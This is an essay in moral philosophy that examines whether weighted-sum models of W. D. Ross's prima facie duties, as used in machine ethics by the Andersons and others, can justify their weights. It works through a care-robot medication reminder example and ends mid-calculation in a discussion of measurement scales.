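# Weighing Ethical Duties by Number: Can Weighted-Sum Models of Prima Facie Duties Be Justified?

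## Ross's prima facie duties and the weighted-sum model

A weighted-sum model of duties is a method for choosing an action when moral duties conflict. The user lists the duties that bear on the case, scores each available action on each duty, multiplies each score by a weight for that duty's importance, and adds up the results for each action. The user then chooses the action with the highest total. Researchers in machine ethics, which tries to build moral constraints into computer systems, adopted the method in the early 2000s because a program that must apply several duties needs a definite way to choose one action.

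The picture of morality behind the weighted-sum model is older and owes most to the philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971). In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) held that people have a handful of basic duties, which he called prima facie duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) describes this notion as the most innovative element of his theory. Ross thought that these duties often conflict and that no general ranking settles the conflicts, so he left them to judgement about the particular case. The weighted-sum model replaces that judgement with numbers, which raises the question of what could make one set of numbers right and another wrong. Ross never had to answer that question.

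### Several duties, none of them absolute

Ross was arguing against two simpler theories. Kant held that certain duties, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, never give way to a duty like relieving distress. G. E. Moore held that there is only one duty, to produce as much good as possible. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose, but could prevent a serious accident by not turning up, should break the promise. This case is a problem for Kant's view. Moore's view gives the right answer, but Ross thought it did so for the wrong reason.

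Ross supposes that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, that breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, and that nothing else differs. Moore's theory requires breaking the promise. Ross thinks that hardly anyone would accept this on reflection, and that only a much larger gap would justify letting A down. A defender of Moore can reply that other things are never equal, since every broken promise weakens trust in promises. Suppose, then, that keeping the promise adds x units of good through its effect on trust, and that breaking it removes y. Ross raises the immediate good of breaking it to slightly more than 1,000 + x + y. Breaking the promise then produces slightly more good even after counting the effects on trust, but the difference still seems too small to justify it. He adds the case of two men dying alone together, where a broken promise could not affect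 anyone's general confidence in promises, yet the duty to keep it seems to remain.

Ross openly appealed to what people think when they reflect. He took the convictions of thoughtful people to be the data of ethics, much as sense-perceptions are the data of a science. A determined utilitarian can reject these data, but anyone who accepts them must weigh the promise against the good that breaking it would do. One extra unit of good is not enough to justify breaking the promise, but some larger amount is, and Ross gives no figure for it.

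The promise and the benefit to B each ground what Ross calls a prima facie duty, a consideration that counts for or against an action and that other considerations can outweigh. On his more careful definition, an act is a prima facie duty if being of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise, would make it a duty proper if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. A duty proper is what one ought to do given all the prima facie duties in the situation. Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie duty" because it suggests a type of duty, which a prima facie duty strictly is not, and a first impression that may be an illusion, whereas he meant an objective fact about the situation. Later philosophers often say "pro tanto duty" instead, from the Latin for "to that extent".

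Ross offered a list of seven, and claimed neither completeness nor finality for it:

- fidelity: keeping promises, including the implicit promise not to lie that comes with entering a conversation
- reparation: making good the wrongs one has done
- gratitude: returning services that others have done one
- justice: bringing about a distribution of happiness that fits people's merits
- beneficence: improving the condition of others
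- self-improvement: improving one's own virtue or intelligence
- non-maleficence: not injuring others

A few pages later he was already regrouping the entries, with beneficence, self-improvement and justice all falling under a general duty to produce good.

Ross compares prima facie duties to forces to explain how they determine a duty proper, though they may not literally add up to one. Gravity pulls a body towards each of its neighbours, and the body's actual movement depends on all the pulls at once. Similarly, an act tends to be right in virtue of one feature and wrong in virtue of another, and only its whole nature makes it right or wrong overall. Ross warns against pressing the comparison, since a promise does not cause an act to be right in the way that a mass causes a body to move. Still, the comparison matters for any scheme of weighing because it shows that an outweighed duty continues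 to count, just as a force continues to act on a body that moves against it. Ross observes that someone who rightly breaks a promise in order to relieve distress still feels compunction and owes it to the promisee to make up for the breach somehow.

### Stringency without a ranking

Critics usually object that such a list gives people no principle for deciding what to do when the duties on it conflict. Ross anticipated this objection and first replied that Moore is no better off. A person who must choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure can rely only on an opinion about which is the greater good, and that opinion has no more logical basis than an opinion about which of two duties is more urgent. Ross conceded that this only shows his opponent to be in the same position, so he added an argument of his own. When he asks what makes him sure of a duty, he finds in one case that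 he made a promise and in another that he wronged someone. Neither ground seems to reduce to the other, and he sees no reason to assume in advance that they must.

That is a decent argument for there being several duties, but it does not rule out a ranking of them, since several grounds of duty could have a fixed order or fixed weights. When Ross denies that there is a ranking, he mostly reports what he finds. In one passage he writes flatly that no principle leads from an act's various good and bad tendencies to a verdict on the whole act. In another he says that no general rules for comparing the stringency of duties can be laid down "so far as I can see". He offers no proof in either passage. A well-supported set of weights would have surprised him and forced him to retract those remarks, but most of the theory could stay as it was.

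Ross did compare some duties. He held that non-maleficence is "of a more stringent character" than beneficence, so it is generally wrong to kill one person to save another, or to steal in order to give to the poor. He also considered the duties to keep promises, repair wrongs and return services highly stringent. A promise normally takes priority over an act of benevolence, and gives way only when the promise is comparatively trivial and the good at stake is very great. Expressed as weights, these comparisons are inequalities. They imply that non-maleficence should have a larger weight than beneficence, but not whether that weight should be slightly larger or fifty times as large.

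The rest is judgement, in which Ross had only modest confidence. He believed that the general principles are self-evident to a mature mind that attends to them, as an axiom of arithmetic is. Verdicts about particular acts are not self-evident, because a person who sees that an act is prima facie right in one respect and prima facie wrong in another usually knows that he is uncertain about the verdict. Nor do verdicts follow from the principles. Even someone who knew exactly how far an act would benefit his benefactors and harm other people could not deduce whether to do it. Ross likens this to judging a poem, where the reader notices particular beauties and defects but does not infer an opinion of the whole from them. Any act will also affect many people in ways that nobody can foresee.

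Ross therefore sees "much truth" in calling the right act a fortunate act. He still thinks moral reflection is worthwhile, because people who think hard about the features of an act are more likely to do their duty than people who act on caprice, and "with this greater likelihood we must be content". On the comparison itself, he quotes Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception.

### A standard of rightness and a decision procedure

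Moral philosophers distinguish a standard of rightness from a decision procedure, and concluding that Ross had no theory of what to do when duties conflict confuses the two. A standard of rightness is the condition that makes an act right, whether or not anyone can tell which acts meet it. A decision procedure is a series of steps that a person or a machine can follow to choose an act.

A moral theory's standard of right action can differ a good deal from the procedure it recommends for everyday decisions. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, which defends a utilitarian ethics for care robots, draws on R. M. Hare's "two-level" utilitarianism to make this distinction. On Hare's view, the right act is the one with the best consequences, but people who are short of time and information should follow the ordinary moral rules about promises and lies instead of trying to calculate consequences.

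Ross says that right acts are those that have "the greatest balance of prima facie rightness" over prima facie wrongness, among all the acts open to the agent. Olsen (2015), in *Variations on Some Rossian Themes*, turns this standard into an explicit formula. For each act, the formula adds up the strengths of the prima facie duties in its favor and subtracts the total strength of those against it. An act is obligatory exactly when, and because, its result is larger than that of every alternative.

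"Sum" is Olsen's word here. Ross writes of a balance and of one side outweighing the other, but elsewhere in the same chapter he seems to say that the agent studies the situation until one duty appears more incumbent than any other, and then does that one. In Olsen's example, one duty of strength 5 favours act A, and two duties, of strengths 4 and 3, favour act B. A is obligatory if the strongest single duty decides, but B is obligatory, by 7 to 5, if strengths add. Olsen finds the second verdict more plausible and charitably attributes the passage about the most incumbent duty to loose writing. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, however, summarises Ross as holding that one duty overrides the rest. The weighted-sum model needs Olsen's reading or something close to it, and Ross's text supports that reading well but doesn't quite require it.

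More radically, *More Right than Wrong* argues that Ross never makes sense of the relation between prima facie duty and duty proper, and that philosophers should drop the separate idea of duty proper and speak only of what a person has most duty to do. This changes less for the weighted-sum model than one might expect, because a model that picks the action with the highest total can call that action "what one has most duty to do" about as easily as "one's duty proper".

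Ross offers no procedure for resolving conflicts between duties, beyond the advice to reflect as fully as possible. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, treat this as a serious defect. They require an ethical theory to be consistent, complete, practical and in agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists, and they argue that Ross's theory can fail all four requirements without an objective decision procedure. It is inconsistent because one duty can imply that an act is right while another implies that it is wrong. It is incomplete and impractical because it does not single out an action. And a person who resolves conflicts by intuition can rationalise whatever he feels like doing by declaring the convenient duty the weightiest.

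The charge of inconsistency fails. A promise that counts in favour of an act does not contradict a harm that counts against it, any more than two forces on one body contradict each other, and Ross introduced the term "prima facie" to make this point. The charge of incompleteness is not quite fair either, because in every situation, ties aside, some act has the greatest balance, even if nobody can tell which. The other two worries are more serious. A nurse who has no way of working out the balance can make little use of it, and an engineer can make none. A person who judges it by feel has little protection against his own wishes.

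Ross would probably not have been troubled by a standard that nobody can compute. In a footnote to the example of the 1,000 and 1,001 units, he says that goodness has a definite amount, although people cannot measure it accurately. His claim is about goodness, not the stringency of duties, but if stringency is similar, there is a fact about which act has the greatest balance, and people can have only fallible opinions about it.

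### The formula, and two early programs

The weighted-sum model can be written in one line. For an action $a$,

$$V(a) = w_1 s_1(a) + w_2 s_2(a) + \dots + w_n s_n(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, s_i(a).$$

Here $n$ is the number of duties that bear on the case. The score $s_i(a)$ measures how far action $a$ satisfies duty $i$ (if positive) or violates it (if negative). The weight $w_i$ measures how much duty $i$ counts relative to the other duties. $V(a)$ is the total for the action, and the model picks the action with the highest total. If two actions tie for the highest total, the model permits either.

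Ross's standard, as Olsen states it, and the weighted-sum formula both add up the strengths of duties. For Ross, the strength of a duty belongs to the duty as it stands in a particular case; he says that each one is more or less incumbent "according to the circumstances". The formula splits that strength into two factors. The score varies from case to case and reflects the circumstances, such as how bad the harm is or how solemn the promise was. The weight belongs to the duty in general and stays the same across cases. A full set of weights is therefore a general rule for comparing the stringency of duties, which Ross said he could not find. By including such a rule, the model adds more to his theory than its simple notation suggests.

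The justification the weights need also depends on whether the formula is meant as a standard of rightness or as a decision procedure. As a standard of rightness, it implies that there are correct weights and that acts are right because of their totals. If it is a decision procedure, it implies only that a person or robot who follows it will do the right thing often enough, whatever makes acts right. A defence of the weights that supports this weaker claim may fall well short of supporting the stronger one.

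Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen were among the first to turn such sums into software. They began with hedonistic act utilitarianism, a theory that hardly needs weights. It holds that the right act is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, with everyone's pleasure counting equally. Their program Jeremy, which the Andersons' project site, Machine Ethics, dates to a 2004 workshop, computes the theory's verdicts. It is named after Jeremy Bentham, who spoke of "moral arithmetic". In *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2011) later called the theory ideally suited to the task.

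Anderson and colleagues describe a program, Jeremy, in which the user names everyone each action affects and roughly estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be for each person and how likely that result is. The program converts the first estimate, which ranges from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", into 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2, and the second into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds the products for each action, and reports the action with the highest sum. In an invented example, an outing is somewhat likely to be very pleasurable for one person and very likely to be somewhat displeasurable for another, so it scores 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. An evening at home is somewhat likely to be somewhat pleasurable for the first person and would be neutral for the second, so it scores 1 × 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, and the program recommends staying in.

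The multipliers in Jeremy are likelihoods. Nobody has to weigh one duty against another, because utilitarianism contains only one. The theory does need a weight for each person, but that weight is the same for everyone. One can dispute whether 0.8 is the right number for "very likely", but that dispute is about probability rather than the importance of a duty.

The three researchers did not think the theory behind Jeremy was true. It could permit killing one person to save five, which they say most ethicists find unacceptable. They turned to Ross's theory and, in the same year, built W.D., a program named after his initials. It gave each of his duties a weight and chose the action with the highest weighted total. This raises a question that did not arise for Jeremy, which is how to set the weights. Ross's theory has no rule like "everyone counts for one" to settle it. He lists seven duties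 and makes a few remarks about their stringency, but declines to generalise.

Anderson and colleagues' 2006 article gives no set of weights for the seven duties and derives none from Ross's text. They judge that simply assigning linear weights to the duties "isn't sufficiently expressive" to capture how the duties relate to one another. By then they had turned to programs that learn a rule from the verdicts of expert ethicists, though they acknowledged that such a system can learn only as far as the experts agree. They kept the scoring scale, on which −2 marks a serious violation of a duty, −1 a less serious one, 0 no effect either way, +1 minimal satisfaction and +2 maximal satisfaction. A single score can combine the effect's intensity, its duration and the number of people affected.

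### The reminder case

A small invented example helps show what the weights do. Its setting and scale resemble those in the Andersons' work on a robot that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine.

A care robot looks after a patient at home. A dose is due, the robot has reminded the patient, and the patient refuses to take it. The robot can Notify, which means telling the nurse in charge, or it can Accept, which means treating the refusal as final. Three duties bear on the choice. Non-maleficence and beneficence are on Ross's list. Respect for autonomy is not. It comes from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, and Anderson and colleagues connect it with the move away from paternalism in medicine. The scores are these:

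| Duty | Notify | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | +1 | −1 |
| Beneficence | +1 | −1 |
| Autonomy | −1 | +2 |

Missing the dose would probably do the patient some harm, but not severe harm, and taking it would improve the patient's life somewhat, so the upper two rows contain ones. The +2 means the robot would be acting on a refusal it takes to be fully autonomous, from a patient who understands the situation, is free of outside pressure, and is not impaired by pain or confusion. Notify gets only −1 on autonomy because telling a nurse goes against the patient's wishes but doesn't force the patient to take the medicine.

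Start with every weight at 1:

$$V(\text{Notify}) = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1, \qquad V(\text{Accept}) = -1 - 1 + 2 = 0.$$

Notify wins, 1 to 0. The multiplications have dropped out of this calculation because every duty has a weight of 1, which is as definite a claim about how the duties compare as any other choice of weights would be. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* also shows no weights when it presents the Andersons' robot, and simply adds the scores. Early on, when waiting does no harm, the paper gives reminding the patient the scores (0, 0, −1) and not reminding her (0, 0, 2), in the order of the table above. The totals are −1 and 2, so the robot doesn't remind her. Later, when the missed dose has become a considerable threat, reminding her scores (1, 1, −1).

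Now keep the weights of non-maleficence and beneficence at 1 and let the weight of autonomy be $w$. The totals become

$$V(\text{Notify}) = 1 + 1 - w = 2 - w, \qquad V(\text{Accept}) = -1 - 1 + 2w = 2w - 2.$$

Accept has the higher total when $2w - 2 > 2 - w$, which simplifies to $w > 4/3$. At $w = 4/3$ both actions total 2/3, so the model ranks them equally. At $w = 1.2$ Notify has the higher total, 0.8 to 0.4, and at $w = 1.5$ Accept does, 1 to 0.5.

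Ross's remarks on stringency do not settle the matter. With all three weights free, Accept wins when

$$w_{\text{aut}} > \tfrac{2}{3}\,(w_{\text{nonmal}} + w_{\text{ben}}).$$

Suppose a designer follows Ross in treating non-maleficence as more binding than beneficence, and raises the weight of non-maleficence from 1 to 1.5. The turning point rises from 4/3 to 5/3. This makes it harder for autonomy to prevail but doesn't settle whether it does. Ross didn't include a duty of autonomy on his list, and he made no comparison that would help.

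Two designers could agree about everything in the table, including how much harm the missed dose would do and how clear-headed the patient is, and still give autonomy different weights. If one set the weight at 1.2 and the other at 1.5, and both did the arithmetic correctly, the first robot would call the nurse and the second would not. The weights are inputs to the formula, so neither designer can use it to work out whether the weight should be above or below 4/3.

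## The objection that the weights have no stated criterion

In the reminder case, the designer who gives autonomy a weight of 1.2 builds a robot that calls the nurse, and the designer who gives it 1.5 builds one that doesn't. If the patient's daughter asks the second designer why the robot didn't call the nurse, he can show her the sum. If she then asks why autonomy counts for 1.5, the sum is no help, and he may have nothing else to offer. The objection has four premises:

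1. When duties conflict, the model's verdict depends on the weights.
2. The total justifies the verdict only if there is a justification for the weights.
3. Only a criterion, meaning a stated standard that makes one set of weights correct or better than another, can justify weights.
4. The models state no criterion.

If all four are true, weighted sums fail to justify their verdicts in conflicts between duties, which are the cases people wanted the model for.

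### When the weights decide the verdict

In any conflict between two actions, the verdict depends on the weights, because each action does better than the other on at least one duty and so scores higher under some set of positive weights. In the reminder case, a large enough weight on autonomy will reverse a verdict for Notify.

The exact number matters much less than the objection suggests. With the other two weights at 1, the robot calls the nurse for any positive autonomy weight below 4/3, whether the designer picked 0.3 on a whim or 1.2 after long study. To justify the call, the designer needs a reason to put the weight below 4/3, but not a reason to pick a specific number.

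A verdict can also have support from outside the model. A nurse who thinks the case through and concludes that the robot should tell her has a reason that does not depend on the sum, but then the sum adds nothing to her reason. The second premise holds in a modest form: a total gives people a reason to accept a verdict only if they have some reason to think that the weights belong on the side of the line that gives that verdict.

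Scores need justifying too. If Accept scored +1 on autonomy instead of +2, the turning point would move from 4/3 to 2 and both robots would call the nurse. A designer can defend a score with facts about the case, such as how clear-headed the patient is or what a missed dose does to her, but no facts about the patient show how much autonomy matters compared with harm.

### Whether weights need a criterion

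The premise that only a criterion can justify weights is the most doubtful of the four, and philosophers argued about it long before these programs existed. The political philosopher John Rawls called the issue the priority problem. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) uses "intuitionism" for any view that has several first principles, which can conflict, and no explicit method for weighing them. Williams (1995), in *What does intuitionism imply?*, points out that this changed the term's meaning. In the 1950s and 1960s, philosophers took intuitionism to be a view about how people know moral truths, and Ross was one of its standard examples. A commentary, *Rawls, Intuitionism and the Priority Problem* (2011), objects that Rawls treats the doctrine unfairly by using it only as a sceptical foil for his own priority rules. That may be fair to the older intuitionists, but Rawls's sense is the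 relevant one here, because a list of duties without weights is intuitionist in that sense whatever its designer thinks about self-evidence.

Rawls illustrates the problem with two principles for judging a society, one favouring the greatest total satisfaction and the other favouring its equal distribution. Each arrangement of society is a point on a graph, with total satisfaction on one axis and equality on the other. A curve joins the points that a person considers equally just, and its slope shows how much extra satisfaction that person would require to make up for a small loss of equality. Two people who accept both principles can still draw very different curves. One may consider two arrangements equally just while the other clearly prefers one, and the principles do not imply that either person is mistaken.

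Rawls says an intuitionist can accept that such curves exist and that an observer who knew them could predict a person's judgements. But the intuitionist denies that any ethical standard shows the curves to be reasonable. A weighted sum is the kind of mathematical function Rawls has in mind. If a program reproduced every decision of a careful nurse, its weights would describe how she balances autonomy against harm, but people could still ask whether she balances them well.

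Rawls doesn't quite accept the premise himself. He finds nothing irrational in intuitionism and says it may be true. He thinks the only way to refute it is to produce the criteria that the intuitionist says do not exist. But he also holds that where people cannot explain their weights by reasonable ethical criteria, "the means of rational discussion have come to an end", and he calls an intuitionist view of justice "but half a conception". He thinks people who balance the same principles differently have different conceptions of justice. On that view, a designer who changes a weight from 1.2 to 1.5 changes the robot's ethics, even if the change looks like tuning.

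Rawls also limits the objection by conceding that if people's intuitive judgements of priority are similar, it makes no practical difference that nobody can state the principles behind them. If every competent nurse wanted to hear about refusals like this one, few people would worry about the missing derivation. The lack of stated principles becomes a problem when people's judgements differ or they have none. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* gives the example of someone who has promised to clean his elderly parents' gutters today, and then hears that a friend he owes a favour has broken down in his car. Ross would leave this to intuition, but the article objects that people may have no intuition about the case, or may have different ones.

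Critics of Ross charge that his duties are an unsystematic heap and that he gives no guidance in conflicts because he refuses to rank them. McNaughton (1996), in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, answers the first charge by showing how Ross derives many everyday duties from a few basic ones. The duty to obey the law, for example, rests on gratitude for what the state provides, on an implicit promise made by living there, and on the good that laws do. The duty not to lie rests on fidelity and non-maleficence, so a parent who bluffs in the card game Cheat does nothing even prima facie wrong. McNaughton compares the basic duties to Euclid's axioms, since Euclidean geometry is systematic even though it has five axioms instead of one.

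This answers the charge of disorder well. McNaughton attributes to Ross a middle position on ranking, in which no duty always overrides the others but some kinds of duty are weightier by nature. A lighter duty therefore needs a stronger instance to outweigh a heavier one. The agent has to consider both the general weight of each duty and the weight of the particular instance, which is close to the formula's division into weights and scores.

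McNaughton also shows that Ross's examples support weaker conclusions about weights than they seem to. When the choice is whether to kill one person to keep another alive, one person dies either way, so beneficence favours neither course and any positive weight for non-maleficence is enough to condemn the killing. Ross says that non-maleficence is the more binding duty, but this example would fit a model that gave it a smaller weight than beneficence. His remarks on stringency therefore give a designer even less information about the weights than a list of inequalities would.

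A follower of Ross might also have a reason not to want a criterion. Berker (2007) reports in *Particular Reasons* that pluralists deny that any finite set of rules could determine which duty outweighs which. If there were such rules, one could join them to the basic principles and get a single master principle. A complete weighted-sum model does this, since "choose the action with the highest total" is one principle that covers every case. But joining principles need not unify them. Euclid's five axioms would still be five separate assumptions if they were written as one long sentence, and a promise and a harm likewise remain separate grounds of duty inside the formula. The model keeps Ross's view that there are several basic duties but gives up his view that conflicts between them need judgement. Mill wanted something stronger, a single standard that would settle conflicts between the other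 principles and explain their weights.

Berker adds that a person can weigh reasons without giving them numbers or adding anything up. Someone choosing between two flats may list the pros and cons, consider how much each matters, and decide. If such judgement can justify a decision, justification doesn't always require a criterion. But this doesn't justify fixed weights. Ross trusted judgement about the case in front of the agent, whereas a designer gives autonomy a weight of 1.5 before the patient has refused anything, and the system then applies it to cases that nobody has considered. Hardly anyone has an intuition that autonomy counts for 1.5. A designer could say that 1.5 fits people's judgements about particular cases, but that fit is itself a criterion, good or bad. So the premise holds for fixed weights, provided that "criterion" covers standards as modest as this one.

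### Correctness, precision and authority

People who call the weights arbitrary may mean that nothing makes any weights correct, that nobody could know the correct ones precisely enough, or that nobody had the authority to set them. These complaints are independent. There might be a correct weight for autonomy that nobody can discover, much as Ross thought that goodness has a definite amount which people cannot measure. An engineer might choose the correct weight by luck without having the authority to set it for other people's parents. A hospital committee might adopt a weight of 1.5 after properly consulting patients and staff, even if no weight is correct.

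The complaint about precision is the easiest to answer, because the model's verdicts depend less on the exact weights than the decimals suggest. If non-maleficence and beneficence each have a weight of 1 and all scores are whole numbers from −2 to +2, two actions can differ by at most 8 on those two duties combined and by at most 4 on autonomy. Any weight for autonomy at which the verdict changes must then be a fraction with a numerator of at most 8 and a denominator of at most 4. No such fraction lies between 5/4 and 4/3, so weights of 1.26 and 1.33 give the same verdict in every case the scale can express. A designer who chooses 1.3 therefore has to defend a range rather than an exact value, although the range is still narrow.

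Showing that a weight falls within a reasonable range does not show that the right people chose it. Rawls uses the example of fair wages to explain why it matters who chooses. Institutions already weigh skill, training, effort, responsibility, danger and need against each other when they set pay. Their weighting tends to reflect who has power, and people favour the criteria that benefit them, so the well-trained stress training and those without it stress need. Similar pressures could affect the weights in a care robot. A manufacturer afraid of lawsuits might prefer a low weight for autonomy, so that the robot calls the nurse often, while a care home short of nurses might prefer a high one.

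Rawls asks which principles people would agree to in a fair situation of choice, which he calls the original position, and holds that they would also choose the rules of priority. On his theory, their choice would make the weights correct and also give them authority. Ross could not accept this, since he thought of the stringency of a duty as a fact that people try to perceive. A designer who wants to answer the daughter has to decide whether to defend the weights as correct or as authorized. The designer could get a mandate for the weights from a vote, but the vote would be poor evidence that they match the moral facts, and the designer would still need a mandate even if they did match.

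### Intuition and numbers in machine ethics

The objection applies to the program W.D. as its designers described it in 2006, but not to all later work. The Andersons turned to the judgements of ethicists, and Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit propose learning from a set of cases with given verdicts. Agreement with such verdicts is a criterion, so the question is then whether it is a good one.

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, argue against basing machine ethics on intuitions. They quote the Andersons as saying that ethicists' intuitions determined both how well each action satisfied the duties and which action was preferable. In one of the cases, a patient refuses a medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable. Hooker and Kim score notifying as (0, 1, −2) and not notifying as (0, −1, 2), in the order non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy. The Andersons take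 the correct answer, not to notify, from the bioethicists Buchanan and Brock. Their program learned a rule from such cases rather than fitting weights, but a weighted sum would give the same answer whenever $w_{\text{ben}} < 2w_{\text{aut}}$. Even a verdict that everyone trusts may therefore rule out only some rather extreme weights.

Hooker and Kim object that an intuition is not an argument, that experiments have found that intuitions shift with morally irrelevant features of the situation, and that professional ethicists' intuitions are much like everyone else's. Their evidence for this last claim is thin. They concede in a footnote that the work they cite examined whether ethicists' behaviour matches their beliefs, and did not study their intuitions directly. They also argue that relying on human intuition defeats the purpose of machine ethics, since one reason for building self-driving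 cars is to remove human error. But missing a red light, for example, is an error of attention, and is no evidence against the driver's moral judgement.

Hooker and Kim's argument from disagreement is better. The Andersons hold that a machine should not be allowed to decide cases on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may be unable to avoid deciding, because not making a choice is itself a choice. The reminder case supports their reply, since a robot that does nothing when the patient refuses has in effect chosen Accept.

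Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, raises a related doubt about GenEth, a later program by the Andersons that learns principles from ethicists' judgements. On 24 questions, its answers matched those of five ethicists 88% of the time. Arvan thinks the questions, one of which was about a bale of hay in the driver's lane, were too easy for this to mean much. A criterion based on agreement works best in easy cases, which are the ones people least need it for.

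Hooker and Kim also give an example in which the numbers seem to be chosen to fit the verdict. A company could please the media and its shareholders by sending an innocent manager to prison. If 10,000 people each gain one unit of benefit, the violation of her autonomy has to score −10,001 to rule this out, whereas −2 would be enough with only one shareholder. They see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people benefit. The calculation goes well beyond the Andersons' scale, which stops at 2. A designer could use −10,001 in both cases and get both right, but that score would no longer be enough with 20,000 shareholders. A designer who keeps raising the number to get the verdict he already wanted can't cite the number as his reason for that verdict.

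Hooker and Kim's remedy is to drop the weights and derive rules from the consistency of an agent's reasons. In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, Lucas and Comstock instead defend a utilitarian robot against the complaint that ethics cannot be reduced to numbers. They admit that the complaint has some force, since a man who arrives fifteen minutes late for a friend's wedding and offers him $15 has misunderstood friendship. But they reply that anyone who builds ethics into a machine has to put numbers on values, so the difficulty is no worse for utilitarians than for followers of Ross. They also think the difficulty may be solvable. Patients dislike rating their pain from 1 to 10, but with some urging most give a number or a range such as "between 4 and 6".

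This reply mostly extends the objection about weights to other theories instead of answering it. If two theories both need numbers that nobody can justify, both are in trouble. It is also not clear that every machine ethics needs numbers, since Hooker and Kim's rules do without them. The comparison with pain helps with scores more than with weights. A patient who says "5" is reporting the intensity of one thing, and she is the best authority on it. The weight of autonomy compares two different things, and no one has the authority on it that she has on her own pain.

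Lucas and Comstock can give a better answer. They concede that their imagined robot, HedonMed, would start from expert intuitions, just as the Andersons' robot does, and that setting the initial values is "a critical and controversial matter". But the values would be justified if they led to enough happiness, and experts would revise them as they learned more about what does. This is a stated criterion, and it serves as Mill's umpire. However, autonomy then counts only so far as it contributes to welfare, so someone who adopted Ross's theory because promises and autonomy seemed to matter in their own right loses the reason for adopting it.

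### Unexplained weights and unexplained principles

A defender of weights can reply that every theory leaves something unexplained. Ross gives no deeper reason why promises bind, utilitarians give no deeper reason why happiness is good, and Rawls admits that any ethical view relies on intuition at many points. If we can accept a basic principle without a criterion, perhaps we can accept a basic weight without one too.

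A weight requires people to accept more without explanation than a duty does. Almost everyone who thinks about it agrees that a harm counts against an action, and many people would find it odd to ask for proof. The claim that a harm counts exactly two-thirds as much as an equal violation of autonomy is far more specific, and countless slightly different ratios look just as plausible. Ross thought that only the general principles were self-evident, not verdicts about particular acts, and it is hard to see how a weight could be more evident than the verdicts it produces.

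The difference is one of degree, though, because basic principles can also be controversial. Arvan notes that many Kantians would reject a duty to maximise the prevention of imminent harm, which the Andersons built into GenEth. McNaughton observes that nothing in the structure of Ross's list explains why it includes a duty to repay kindness but not a duty to avenge injuries. A designer who has chosen three duties for the robot has made a large unexplained choice before setting any weights.

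An unexplained number is not a problem in itself. Ross compared duties to forces, and the strength of gravity depends on a constant that physicists have never derived from anything deeper. They accept its value because different people using different equipment have measured nearly the same result. An unexplained weight would be acceptable if people could check it in a comparable way. At present, the designer who chose 1.5 can't point to any measurement that the designer who chose 1.2 got wrong.

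## What a weight measures

The two designers can't settle by measurement whether autonomy should count for 1.2 or 1.5 until they know what the number measures. In the formula, a weight acts as a trade-off rate, which sets how much violation of one duty can be offset by one unit of satisfaction of another. This is narrower than the importance of a duty, which is how people usually describe a weight. If non-maleficence has a weight of 1, an autonomy weight of 1.5 means that satisfying autonomy by one unit makes up for violating non-maleficence by 1.5 units.

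Such a rate depends on the size of the units. A designer who doubled every autonomy score, so that the scale ran from −4 to +4, would have to halve the weight from 1.5 to 0.75 to keep the robot's behavior the same. Autonomy would then seem to count for less than avoiding harm instead of more. The claim that autonomy matters 1.5 times as much as avoiding harm therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units.

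Ross's remark that non-maleficence is more stringent than beneficence also implies a larger weight for non-maleficence only if the two duties are scored in matching units. If −1 on non-maleficence meant causing a bruise and +1 on beneficence meant restoring someone's eyesight, a designer could give beneficence the larger weight without contradicting Ross.

A constant weight also requires a constant rate of exchange between criteria. Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to measurement for decisions with several criteria, describes a consultant choosing an office. He would accept five more minutes of commuting if the share of his clients living nearby rose from 70% to 78%. Starting from 78%, he would want a rise to 88% for the same five minutes. No single weight on percentage points fits both answers, so an analyst has to rescale the percentages until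 the two rises count as equal steps. The weighted-sum model has no such rescaling and assumes that the steps between scores from −2 to +2 are already equal.

### Ordinal scores and relabelling

The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard account of when such an assumption is legitimate. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), he classified scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing information.

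| Scale | Example | Changes that lose nothing | What the numbers allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any relabelling that keeps the order | Comparing higher and lower, taking medians |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | A new unit and a new zero point | Also comparing differences, taking means |
| Ratio | Length | A new unit | Also saying that one thing is twice another |

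A weighted sum needs at least interval scales, as the difference between the totals of two actions shows:

$$V(a) - V(b) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(s_i(a) - s_i(b)\big).$$

Only differences between scores appear on the right, so the choice of zero point doesn't matter. Adding 2 to every autonomy score would raise both totals by $2w$ and leave the verdict unchanged. A designer therefore doesn't need to justify where he draws the line between satisfying a duty and violating it, but he does need every one-point step on the scale to represent an equal difference.

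The verbal labels on the Andersons' scale establish only an order. A "serious" violation is worse than a "less serious" one, but the labels don't show whether it is twice as bad or ten times as bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* makes a similar point about surveys in which people rate their agreement from 1 to 7. There is no obvious reason to think the step from 5 to 6 marks the same increase in strength of opinion as the step from 6 to 7.

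Suppose, then, that a second team relabels −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 as −4, −1, 0, 1, 4. The order is the same, and every verbal description still fits. In the reminder case only one entry changes, the +2 that Accept scores on autonomy, which becomes +4. With every weight at 1, the totals are now

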